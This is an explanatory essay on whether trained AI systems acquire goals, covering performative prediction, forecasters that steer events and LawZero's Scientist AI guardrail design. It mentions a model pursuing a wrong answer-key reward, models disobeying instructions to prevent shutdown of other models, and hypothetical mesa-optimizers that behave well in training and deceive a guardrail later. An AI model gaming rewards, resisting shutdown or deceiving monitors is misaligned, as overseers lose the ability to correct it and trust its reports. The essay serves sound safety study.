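If this training does give the model a goal, it isn't obvious which one. The model might pursue the right answer or the reward, or it might only have picked up good habits. All three produce the same answer to the original problem, but small changes would separate them:

| What guides the model | Divisible by 3 or 5 | Divisible by 3 or 6 | Divisible by 3 or 5, when the answer key wrongly says 53 |
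|---|---|---|---|
| A habit | 47 | 44 | 47 |
| The right answer | 47 | 33 | 47 |
| The reward | 47 | 33 | 53 |

The habit is to count the multiples of each number, add the counts, and subtract the count for their product. This fails in the middle column, where it gives 33 + 16 − 5 = 44. The correct answer is 33, because every multiple of 6 is also a multiple of 3. The last column assumes that the model has somehow found out what is in the answer key.

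The OpenAI model that Højmark and colleagues asked for an odd number behaved as the bottom row of the table describes. But their experiments cover one training run, and what all three rows describe could partly guide the same model.

One problem is that a reward for the final answer gives a model little information about how to get there. Training on prediction corrects the model at every word, whereas a checking program returns a single yes or no for a solution that may be thousands of words long. The FAQ compares this to training a simulated two-legged figure that earns 100 points for crossing a certain line and nothing otherwise. The figure may learn to flop along like a fish, or to exploit a bug that launches it sideways at Mach 7. The FAQ's author considers heavy training on such distant rewards an area of increased risk, because no one knows what goals a model learns from it.

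If a model pursues right answers, its goal would have to be something like solving whatever problem the prompt contains, because it works towards the number 47 in one conversation and a working program in the next. That goal is still conditional in the FAQ's sense, but it would apply to far more prompts than the wish to sell cars.

*How to Count AIs* claims that agents have their own goals. Its reasons are that agents work on a task as they understand it and develop subgoals along the way, and that their aims come from a mixture of training, instructions and stored memories that no human fully controls. This shows that nobody chose the agent's exact goal, but it doesn't show that the agent has a single stable goal instead of a collection of habits. The paper also warns that one AI system may contain competing goals.

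### What training by reward does to prediction

If training by reward turns a predictor into something that chooses words for their consequences, the change should show in what the model writes. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) looks for evidence of this by comparing plain predictors from two families, Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions that developers trained further with human feedback. The reward in this training depends on how much people like a whole response, not on whether a final answer is correct.

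They tested the models on nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, recent BBC news and chat transcripts. The versions trained on feedback were consistently worse at predicting the next word, even in chats similar to those they had learned to produce. Extra training on each collection didn't close the gap. The researchers also had the Llama 2 models guess the last word of narrative passages. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 68.4% before the feedback training to 56.7% after it, and its average number of wrong guesses rose from 7.6 to 10.0. The larger model's accuracy barely changed, from 67.6% to 66.5%, but its average number of wrong guesses rose from 6.2 to 8.6.

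The same models had become very good at predicting their own text. When continuing text it had written, a feedback-trained model gave its first choice of word an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the plain predictors. Li and colleagues then collected 100 responses to each of 80 prompts, using settings that made the wording about equally varied before and after feedback training. In the feedback-trained model, the most common run of ten tokens appeared in 60% of the responses to a prompt. When the model was asked how Python differs from JavaScript, nearly all its responses contained the same phrases in the same order, with different wording in between.

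Li and colleagues think these phrases work as a blueprint. A plain predictor that writes one incoherent word will build on it, and the errors accumulate. If each word had a one in 1,000 chance of making a response incoherent, only 37% of 1,000-word responses would stay coherent. A model can reduce this risk by favouring phrases it can continue reliably. Li and colleagues suggest the trade-off may be fundamental, since an agent has to keep its own future actions predictable while a predictor has to preserve the uncertainty about what other people will write.

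This is the preference for form letters over poems that prediction training would have removed. It is good evidence that the two kinds of training push a model's outputs in different directions, but weaker evidence of a goal, since outputs can be predictable without one. The repeated phrases may be ones that raters liked, or the model may have lost some of its old abilities, as models often do when they learn from new data. To tell these explanations apart, someone could block the model's usual phrases and see whether the rest of the response gets worse.

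### A reasoning model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues tested a reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, on a task with an obvious goal. The model read a text map and moved one square at a time towards a marked square. It tried each of 300 random grids ten times. The grids varied in size, and some were open while others were full of walls. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of its moves were on a shortest route, compared with 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was probably not relying on accidental features of the layout.

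In a further test, a locked door blocked the way. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its moves off the best route took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the goal in the prompt was competing with an association from the training text, where keys usually mean progress in a game. The behaviour fits a mixture of a goal and a habit better than either alone.

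They also trained a small network to reconstruct the map from the language model's internal activity. It identified around 70% of the squares correctly and placed the goal within two squares of its real position on average. An average of 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the reconstructed map had been accurate. Many of the model's mistakes could therefore come from pursuing the goal with a wrong map, as when someone who wants to catch a train walks the wrong way to the station. Some of these moves must fit the reconstructed map by luck, though, since the model has only four moves to choose from.

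Another network predicted the model's next moves from the same activity. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activity from before the model reasoned, and 66.5% using activity from afterwards. For sequences of five or more moves, it was more accurate with the earlier activity. The model seems to start with a rough route and then concentrate on the next step.

None of this proves that the internal map guides the model. When the researchers replaced activity in a single layer to move the goal or the model's own position on this map, the model's choices didn't change. They changed only when the researchers replaced activity in every layer at once, at certain points in the text. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for finding beliefs and desires inside a model are generally too fragile, and that researchers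 should ground them in behaviour. In this study, we do learn more about what affects the model's choices from its behaviour with the useless key than from the reconstructed maps.

The experiment also can't show that training by reward gave the model its goal. Arghal and colleagues didn't test a version from before that training, and the prompt specified where the model should go.

### How developers train the leading models

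The leading models of late 2026 go through both kinds of training. Berger and Dung describe three typical stages. A model first learns to predict the next word in vast amounts of internet text. It then learns to predict the words of high-quality example conversations. Finally, it goes through reinforcement learning on whole responses, with rewards from human evaluators, other models or users. Developers also reward correct answers where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and coding.

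According to Butlin, only the last stage can produce an agent. On the other readings the change is more gradual, because the example conversations already make one character harder for the model to drop. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model first learns to simulate many characters, and that the later stages bring out and refine one of them, the helpful Assistant. Similarly, according to the FAQ, this training probably builds some of the assistant's values into the model, so they no longer depend on the prompt. By Chalmers's argument, a model that never drops the Assistant has the Assistant's goals in at least the "quasi" sense, whichever stage they came from.

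It is less clear whether anything besides the Assistant has goals. *The persona selection model* describes two extreme views. In one, the model is like an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and uses it for its own ends. In the other, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a simulation and has no goals of its own.

The difference matters, Berger and Dung argue, because an agent with a very general goal, such as making as much money as possible, has a reason to use extreme means, including deceiving anyone who might stop it. A model that only plays characters would be expected to use such means only if those characters would. Most characters in human writing wouldn't, but a goal learned from rewards may not have such limits. *The persona selection model* leaves open whether models will stay this close to human characters as developers use more reinforcement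 learning.

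## A forecaster whose forecasts change what happens

The obvious way to get a system that chooses answers for their consequences is to reward it for those consequences. But a system scored only on accuracy could also choose answers this way if its answers affect the events it predicts.

Suppose a newspaper publishes, for each of many similar banks, a forecast q of the probability that customers will rush to withdraw their savings. The customers read the forecast, and a high one frightens them, so the probability of a run is

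P(run) = 0.2 + 0.6q

A forecast of 10% leads to a run 26% of the time, and a forecast of 90% leads to one 74% of the time.

### Two forecasters with the same objective

One way to build the forecaster is to retrain it repeatedly to match what happened. If it starts by forecasting 10%, runs occur at 26% of the banks, so the engineers retrain it to forecast 26%. Runs then rise to 35.6%, the engineers retrain it again, and so on. The gap to 50% shrinks by two fifths each time, and the forecaster settles at 50%, where its forecasts are correct. This procedure does not account for the forecasts causing some of the runs.

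Another forecaster knows the formula and picks q to get the best expected log score, which is the −log p penalty with its sign reversed, so that higher is better:

(0.2 + 0.6q) log q + (0.8 − 0.6q) log(1 − q)

This is −0.693 when q is 50%, and it is highest, at −0.665, when q is about 16.5% or 83.5%. If the forecaster publishes 16.5%, runs happen about 30% of the time, so the forecast is wrong, and the forecaster could calculate that it is.

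The two forecasters have the same objective, but the second also takes account of its own influence. If q rises slightly, the expected score changes at the rate

[(0.2 + 0.6q)/q − (0.8 − 0.6q)/(1 − q)] + 0.6 log(q/(1 − q))

The part in square brackets is what the forecaster gains by changing its forecast while the chance of a run stays the same. The last term is what it gains by changing the chance of a run. Retraining follows only the part in brackets, which is zero at 50%. The second forecaster stops at 16.5%, where the two parts are about +0.97 and −0.97 and cancel out.

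Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, explain why misreporting can pay. They split the expected penalty into a part that comes from the event being hard to predict and a part that comes from the forecast being wrong:

| Forecast | Actual chance of a run | Penalty for unpredictability | Penalty for error | Total |
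|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.5% | 29.9% | 0.610 | 0.055 | 0.665 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 83.5% | 70.1% | 0.610 | 0.055 | 0.665 |

The second forecaster moves the chance of a run away from 50%, which makes runs easier to predict. It gains more from this than it loses by being wrong.

### Stable and optimal forecasts

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this kind of influence makes economic forecasting hopeless. As *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) recounts, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied elections, published formal replies in 1954. A correct forecast can exist even when people react to it, as 50% does in the bank example. One always exists if the event's probability changes without jumps as the forecast changes.

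Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the problem into machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the data that result when people use a model with parameters θ, and distinguish two things that we could mean by the best model:

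- A model is stable if no other model would have a lower average penalty on D(θ), the data that this model produced.
- A model is optimal if its average penalty on its own data is at least as low as any other model's average penalty on the data which that other model would have produced.

For the banks, a forecast of 50% is stable, and forecasts of 16.5% and 83.5% are optimal. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) describes stability as predicting well in hindsight, whereas optimality requires comparison with data that nobody has seen.

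A stable forecast can be far from optimal. In the bank example, the stable forecast scores worse than any other forecast from 8% to 92%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that a predictor can match the outcomes it produces, even within finely divided groups of cases, while performing as badly as possible in the second sense.

Retraining leads to a stable forecast if the forecast's influence on the event is weak enough. With squared error as the penalty, Perdomo and colleagues' condition is that moving the forecast by one percentage point moves the probability of the event by less than one point. The bank example meets this condition because the probability moves by only 0.6 points. But suppose the government guarantees all deposits whenever the forecast is 50% or more, which prevents a run, and a run is certain otherwise. The retrained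 forecast would then alternate between 0% and 100% forever, as in an example from Perdomo and colleagues.

There may also be several stable forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a bank-run example in which forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all come true. Retraining would move a first guess of 50% down to 10%, and one of 70% up to 90%. The final forecast and the number of banks that fail therefore depend on the first guess.

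Ordinary retraining doesn't generally lead to an optimal forecast. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and optimal models are close together when the influence is weak and the penalty is suitably shaped, but their bound is too loose to be informative in the bank example. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, developed methods that search for the optimal model directly. These methods have to account for how the data change when the model changes, which ordinary retraining ignores.

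### Learners that shift their own data

Engineers could also reach the optimal forecast by accident. Suppose twenty regional newspapers each have their own forecaster, and every year the owner replaces the forecasters that scored worst with copies of those that scored best. Across many banks, forecasters that give forecasts near 16.5% or 83.5% will tend to score best, so their copies will spread. The owner selects only for accuracy scores, and no forecaster needs information about its influence on the banks.

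Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this possibility in simple simulations in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. In their terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve a learner's performance. It is hidden if the learner would not learn that behaviour more often than by chance, however long it trained. They asked whether changing the training method could reveal a hidden incentive even if the measure of performance stayed the same.

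In Krueger and colleagues' first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But whenever it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this. The researchers then used population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners in large populations often learned to guess above 0.5, which made them less accurate in one round but made the next round easier to predict.

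The second test is a game in which defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but loses a full point in the next. The researchers set the learners to count only the current round, so they should always have defected. Ordinary training again passed the test, and population-based training often failed it.

Q-learning, the method behind DQN, also failed in three of five runs, cooperating 80–90% of the time, even though there was no selection between learners. This happened because a learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it receives the benefits of earlier cooperation while it cooperates. When it switches to defecting, it soon receives mostly the poor rewards that follow earlier defections, which lowers its estimate of defecting's value. The learner therefore behaves as if it were investing in the future, but only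 because it fails to separate the effect of its present action from that of its last one.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that predicts which kind of article each user will click on. They programmed the simulated users to become more interested in a topic after seeing it at the top of the page, and to visit less often if they disliked what they saw, so the audience changed under either training method. Population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. It caused more change only among learners that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker learners could not exploit these effects.

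The researchers tried to fix this by repeatedly moving learners between copies of the simulation, so that if one made the next round easier, a rival would benefit. This worked well in the two small tests but not in the news simulation. All these environments are far simpler than real ones, but they show that the measure of accuracy doesn't by itself determine whether a system learns to influence its data.

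### Scoring rules for honest forecasts

Choosing a different proper scoring rule doesn't necessarily make the honest forecast the best one. Under a proper scoring rule, such as the log score, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true beliefs, provided the report doesn't affect the event. Squared error is also proper, but it does even worse than the log score in the bank example. The best-scoring forecasts would be 0% and 100%, although runs would then happen 20% and 80% of the time, respectively.

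Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are some kinds of influence under which the best-scoring forecast is not honest. Under fairly mild assumptions, it is almost never exactly honest. For events with two possible outcomes, they found scoring rules that make the error as small as we like, but these rules have to penalize a small error exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. The researchers compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

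Boeken and colleagues suggest penalizing the forecaster for error but not for unpredictability. In the bank example, only the 50% forecast would then have an expected penalty of zero. But no one can tell from a single bank run whether its probability was 30% or 50%. To measure the error, the newspaper would have to publish the same forecast for several similar banks, compare it with the share that had runs, and correct for chance.

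They also discuss conditional forecasts, such as one probability of a bank run if the government guarantees deposits and another if it doesn't. If the forecast affects the banks only through the government's decision, each probability has a correct value that doesn't depend on the forecast. But ordinary scores can still reward lying. Suppose one policy has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%, and a minister picks whichever the forecaster rates higher. An honest forecaster gets an expected squared error of 0.25. If it says the first policy has only a 20% chance, the minister picks the second, and the forecaster's expected error falls to 0.19. The false 20% forecast is never tested, because the minister doesn't try the first policy.

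*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making two or more forecasters compete, so that whatever one gains the others lose. A more predictable outcome then gives no forecaster an advantage over an equally good rival.

### Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

Another approach is to change the question so that the system answers as if nobody will read what it says. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) designed such a system in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. Occasionally, at random, the system's answer is erased before anyone sees it, and an automatic program waits for the event and scores the answer. Otherwise, the system gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read the answer. The system can therefore earn reward only when its answer influences nobody. Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed that the system would manipulate people if it gained by doing so. Their design removes that gain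 without requiring that the system have no goals.

They trained a small network in this way to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a prediction, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero only for predictions that nobody read. For a company that would have earned 6 without a published prediction, the network predicted 6, which was correct if nobody read it. If people did read it, the company earned 7.8. A published prediction of 10.5 would have come true.

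This leads to an objection that critics also make to more ambitious proposals for AI predictors. A forecaster that ignores its own effects predicts what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. Suppose banks have runs 10% of the time when no forecast is published. A forecaster trained on those cases will predict 10%, but once the newspaper prints this, runs will happen 26% of the time. People consult forecasts in order to act on them, so the error arises in just the cases where the forecast is useful. A forecaster that assumed it didn't exist might also be wrong about other things, such as how much electricity its own computers use.

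Armstrong and O'Rourke's design avoids the last problem because the erasures really happen. The forecaster, its computers and its staff exist in those cases, and only one answer is missing. For warnings, the unread case is also often the one we care about. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask about future risks, we want answers that will prove false because people act on them. For example, a regulator who wants to know which banks need help should ask what will happen if nobody is warned.

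But the erasures have to include the cases that matter. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if doctors try the treatment when the answer is erased. If people respond to an erasure by asking a second system the same question, the first may base its answer on what they will do after reading the second system's answer. Bengio and colleagues considered a version in which the predictor imagines that its output has been deleted. They warn that if the imagined situation contradicts the training data, the data don't determine an answer.

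A fuller reply is to ask the system what would happen if the newspaper published a given forecast q. The forecast is then part of the question, so the system doesn't choose it. If q is 10%, an accurate system answers 26%, and if q is 50%, it answers 50%. It describes the world in which people read that forecast, and it gains nothing by changing that world, because q was fixed before it answered. The newspaper can then publish a q for which the answer is also q. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* adopts this approach for LawZero's proposed system.

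This reply meets the objection in principle, but it depends on reliable answers about forecasts that nobody has published. Fornasiere and colleagues call getting such answers an open problem. Experiments would help, but few newspapers would publish a forecast of 90% to test how many banks fail. When several forecasts would each come true if published, someone must also choose among them. An honest forecast can still do harm, because publishing 50% would make runs five times as common as publishing nothing.

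### Whether steering shows a goal

As the forecaster is retrained, its forecasts move from 10% to 50%, which raises the chance of a run from 26% to 50% as a side effect. The forecaster isn't pursuing a better score. Its expected score falls from −0.677 to −0.693 because runs become harder to predict, even though its forecasts now match how often they happen.

Unlike the retrained forecaster, the one that gives 16.5% changes its forecast when it loses its influence. Suppose customers stop reading the forecasts, and runs happen half the time whatever the newspaper prints. The honest forecast is still 50%, so the retrained forecaster stays at 50%. The other forecaster moves from 16.5% to 50% because its forecasts no longer affect whether runs happen. It therefore passes Kenton and colleagues' test for an agent.

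If this forecaster works out the best q from its own model of the customers, the goal seems to belong to it. If the newspapers' owner produced it by copying high-scoring forecasters, it may only have a fixed habit of forecasting 16.5%, which would continue after customers stopped reading, until further selection replaced it. The forecaster and the selection process would then pursue a good score together, but it is doubtful that the forecaster would be doing so alone.

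In either case, the forecaster has the odd goal of steering towards whatever is easy to predict, and it is indifferent to whether the banks survive. A forecast of 83.5% leads to runs at 70% of the banks, and one of 16.5% leads to runs at 30%. The two forecasts score exactly the same, so someone who looked only for a preference about bank runs would not find one.

Steering alone is therefore weak evidence of a goal, as the Q-learner that cooperated because of a correlation also shows. The evidence is much stronger if the system gives up accuracy to make events more predictable, and stops when its answers no longer affect them. A system trained only for accuracy can behave this way, so the claim that such systems have no goals needs the further condition that neither the training nor the system itself selects answers for their effects.

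## A proposed superhuman predictor without goals

Bengio's organisation LawZero has developed the AI Scientist he described in 2023 into a more detailed design called Scientist AI. Its core is a predictor that might one day hold more knowledge than any person. One of the predictor's uses would be to judge whether the actions of other AI systems are safe. LawZero's case for trusting the predictor depends on the claim that engineers can train a system to answer questions without giving it any goals.

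Bengio divides agency into three parts, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions a system can take. A person with locked-in syndrome, who cannot move or speak, has none, however intelligent she is. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome over another, as he explained with his pair of classifiers. He thinks a system needs all three to become dangerous on its own, so removing any one should prevent most of this danger. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, limit the actions to reporting probabilities, and leave out the goals.

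Limiting what the predictor can do protects people less than it may seem to. The bank forecaster also did nothing but publish numbers, yet it changed how many banks had runs. The design's safety therefore depends mostly on the predictor having no goals.

### Separating facts from what people said

A language model learns by imitating people, who have goals. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio pointed to experiments in which AI models disobeyed instructions in order to stop people from shutting down other AI models. He found this hard to explain as a side effect of training by reward, because protecting another model doesn't help a model with its own task. Imitation could explain it, since a person might do the same for someone like herself.

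Scientist AI would learn from much the same text in a different form. A process that LawZero calls contextualization first sorts the records into two kinds. Direct measurements, proven theorems and program outputs become factual statements. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records only that a particular source said it. For example, the data would include the fact that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, without listing the claim itself as a fact.

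The predictor takes in a statement y and some context x, and returns the probability that y is true. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, someone enters the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the predictor returns 0.05. Training aims at the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from starting with a prior and updating it on all the data:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

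Here Dₙ is the set of n records and P₀ is the prior, which favours theories with short descriptions.

Suppose the records include ten web pages saying that a herbal pill cures colds. One theory is that the pill works. The only other theory is that it doesn't work and its maker paid for the pages. If the second theory takes five more bits to describe, a prior that halves a theory's probability for every extra bit makes it 32 times less likely at the start. Both theories explain the pages equally well, so from the pages alone the predictor would give a 97% chance that the pill works. Suppose the records also include measurements from a clinical trial that are 1,000 times more likely if the pill doesn't work. The odds become 1,000 to 32 against the pill, and the probability that it works falls to about 3%.

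A language model continuing one of the maker's pages would still write that the pill works, because the maker claims so on those pages. The earlier answer of 97% was wrong, but LawZero would call it honest because it followed from the prior and the data, not from any benefit to the predictor.

Another component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might account for a record, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is. When the record is a claim, one of the proposed statements must be that the claim is true. This trains the predictor to estimate whether claims are true in fields such as politics, where almost all the data are things people said. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the verified facts mainly teach the predictor a format for statements about the world, which people can then use to ask the predictor about anything.

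A format learned from mathematics and computer programs may not keep its meaning in politics. If it doesn't, Bengio expects the predictor to give unsure answers, with probabilities far from 0 and 1. It might also give confident answers to a slightly different question, such as what respectable sources would say. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* treats the transfer as an assumption and suggests testing it, for instance by checking whether the predictor's answers agree across paraphrases and translations.

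Ordinary code, which LawZero calls the Scaffold, decides which of the predictor's answers to release. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor's answer is 55%. Before releasing this answer, the Scaffold uses the predictor to estimate the probability of serious harm if the user sees it and the probability if the user gets no answer. LawZero sets the first probability at 30%. If the second were 1%, releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, so the Scaffold would withhold it. LawZero calls this check the guardrail.

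### Training that ignores consequences

Training is consequence-invariant if the downstream effects of a model's outputs don't influence how the model is updated. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* applies this requirement to the training objective, the rule for changing the weights and the choice among saved copies of the model. The requirement rules out reinforcement learning that rewards a model for results in the world. It also rules out training on human feedback, where an answer earns reward through its effect on the person rating it. Engineers may not keep whichever copy forecast best after release, so the newspaper owner's method of copying the highest-scoring forecasters is excluded too.

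Ordinary training of an image classifier already meets this requirement. So does the first stage of training a language model, provided that engineers don't choose between versions based on how users respond to them. The predictor may still learn about consequences, including those of its own answers. Records of what happened after an answer can go into the data for a later model, but they can't affect the training run in progress.

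Rewarding accuracy alone would not prevent a predictor from steering the events it predicts. In the paper's example, a marker moves one step left or right along a line at each turn. The predictor publishes the probability of a step to the right, and any value it publishes between 25% and 75% becomes the true probability. It could publish 75% whenever the marker is left of +10 and 25% whenever it is right of +10. All its forecasts would be correct, and it would hold the marker near +10.

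To exclude such steering, the paper also defines consequence-invariance as a mathematical symmetry. Whenever possible futures are relabelled without changing the past or the prior probabilities, for example by swapping left and right, a consequence-invariant predictor gives the relabelled question the same answer as the original. Its probability of a step right from +5 must therefore equal its probability of a step left from −5. The predictor that steers towards +10 fails this test because it gives these steps probabilities of 75% and 25%.

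A predictor that pulls the marker towards zero satisfies the symmetry, as the paper acknowledges, because zero is its own mirror image. A preference for predictable events may also satisfy it. The bank forecaster scored equally well with 16.5% and 83.5%, so an objective that rewarded accuracy after publication would look the same if we swapped bank runs with quiet days. The plain rule against using consequences does exclude that objective. The paper leaves the exact relationship between the rule and the symmetry to future work.

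### Why a dangerous predictor should be unlikely

No real training run would reach the posterior exactly, so LawZero also argues that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous approximation to it. The designers choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail, rather than never answering, raises the chance of that event by more than a set amount.

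The argument begins with the claim that serious harm takes many errors that fit together. The paper imagines the predictor screening the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 healthy users through 100 critical replies each, it would have to underestimate the danger 10,000 times. If 1% of predictors made any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be

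0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

Dangerous predictors should therefore be extremely rare among networks with random weights. The argument holds only if they are rare at every level of training loss, so the paper groups predictors into bands with similar losses and considers the share of dangerous ones in each band. As training lowers the loss, the predictor moves from band to band. Because training is consequence-invariant, it never rewards a predictor for causing harm, and it could favour dangerous predictors within a band only by accident.

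Theorem 5.26 combines these claims:

probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the most by which training multiplies that share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million at every step of training. The proof is short, because a share that is at most C × R in every band is also at most C × R overall. The theorem requires only that C be finite, but the bound is useful only if C × R is far below 1. With the same R and a C of 10 billion, the bound would be 10, which doesn't limit a probability.

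The theorem is about harm, so it doesn't show that the predictor has no goals. A predictor that pursued a harmless goal would not count as dangerous, and one that made the same mistake about harm everywhere would count as dangerous even if it had no goal.

The paper also lists many things the theorem does not cover, including misuse, isolated honest mistakes, interactions between several predictors, and agents built on top of the predictor. It measures danger by the posterior's estimates, so the guarantee does not cover a hazard that the data don't reveal. It also assumes that the guardrail would be good enough if the predictor matched the posterior exactly. That assumption could fail, because many answers that are each safe to release could add up to something harmful. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes the argument as "a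 formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee".

### Whether dangerous predictors are rare

Critics can accept the theorem and still doubt that R is small. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio asked, "What evil can come from a randomly initialised neural net?" But a network with random weights is harmless mainly because it is bad at everything. Late in training, the argument compares the trained predictor with the extremely rare random networks that have the same low loss. Those networks would predict about as well as the trained one, so incompetence would no longer make them safe.

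The chatbot calculation also depends heavily on the errors being independent. Suppose one predictor in a hundred treats gradual flattery as harmless. That mistake alone could produce all 10,000 errors, and the dangerous share would be 1% instead of 10^−20,000. Neural networks often make related errors because they use the same internal features to answer many questions.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* calls its 1% figure illustrative and says that the theorem doesn't assume independence. It adds in an appendix that the argument for rarity can fail if harmful errors lie along directions in which predictors with the same loss commonly differ. LawZero replies that most possible errors are unrelated to any particular harmful plan. This is plausible for an elaborate plan to escape human control, which needs many different errors, but less convincing for harms that could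 follow from one widespread misunderstanding.

Nobody can calculate R or C directly, so the paper proposes that researchers train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many dangerous ones would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

### A predictor that models itself

A capable predictor will probably work out that people act on its answers, as they did on the bank forecasts. LawZero argues that the predictor could fully understand its influence and still have no reason to use it, because training never made an answer more likely based on its consequences.

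LawZero explains in a footnote that a system "cares" about the consequences of its outputs, in a minimal sense, if those consequences influence the outputs. Read literally, this definition covers the guardrail, because the predictor's estimate of harm depends on the consequences of releasing an answer. But the estimate does not depend on the consequences of reporting it, whereas a predictor with a goal might report a low risk to get the answer released.

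The predictor also needs to treat a proposed answer differently from one it has given. If it learned that it had put the chance of a bank run at 90%, it could reasonably take this as evidence that the bank was in trouble, much as we would if a well-informed friend had said so. It shouldn't conclude this from a number that the Scaffold has only proposed. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that this distinction matters only if the predictor models the process that generates its own reports. It adds that when several forecasts would each come true, the Scaffold chooses among them.

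### Planning inside the network

A goal could also arise without a reward for consequences. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described how training might produce a network that searches for options that do well by some internal standard, because searching helps it with its task. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer. Its internal standard could differ from the training objective, and a network that understood its situation might behave well during training so that it could pursue a different goal later.

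Part of this has happened on a small scale in the Leela chess network, which learned to look ahead although it was trained only to match the results of earlier searches. Planning would be at least as useful to a predictor of human affairs but, as with Leela, the predictor might use it only to predict what others will choose. The predictor would have a goal only if it used planning to choose its own answers.

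*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* replies that the predictor can cause serious harm only by underestimating risks in a coordinated way, whether its errors come from a hidden planner or from ordinary inaccuracy. The training objective penalizes such errors, and the theorem covers any that remain. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long deception harder.

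A hidden planner might not need a memory, since every copy of the network has the same weights and could respond to the same cue in the same way. Questions about harm would be easy to recognize because the guardrail's questions follow a standard form. In theory, the objective penalizes every departure from the posterior on these questions, but nobody can compute the posterior, and there are no recorded correct answers about future harms. Training would have to detect false answers largely through their inconsistency with the predictor's other answers, so a consistent set of false answers would be the hardest to detect.

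The paper concedes that the network could hold beliefs it cannot express in language, and that requiring explanations in plain statements only partly solves the problem. It says consistent deception would probably be difficult because the same falsehood would have to hold up when reworded, translated and compared with everything it implies. This is a good reason to think that such a planner is unlikely, but the theorem doesn't provide an independent reason. If training tended to produce hidden planners because they predict well, C would be large.

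### Capability without goals

Another objection is that a system without goals would be too weak to compete. A predictor that only answers questions would fall behind an AI system that runs experiments and looks things up, as scientists do. According to an appendix to the paper, the whole system can do both while the predictor remains passive. The Scaffold can search the web or run a simulation, then include the results in a question to the predictor.

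The paper requires that each tool call serve to make the current answer more accurate, and that its result not train the predictor to steer the world through later calls. If engineers use a learned component to choose the calls, the paper recommends judging it by whether it improves the fit to the posterior, not by whether it causes some effect in the world.

But that component would choose actions because they lead to useful information. On Butlin's account, it could easily have a goal, though a narrow one. The risk resembles that of the forecaster that made bank runs more predictable, because some ways of getting information also change what the information is about. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a guardrail could reject harmful experiments, and described a system that chose experiments for their information as agentic.

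### Making an agent from the predictor

Like the hospital's network, the predictor could become part of an agent if a program queried it about actions and acted on the answers. Critics had called this a flaw because anyone could do it. In the interview, Bengio described it as the next stage of the research, after using the predictor as a guardrail. The program would search for actions likely to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He added that even the guardrail makes an agentic choice, although its only goal is to avoid harm.

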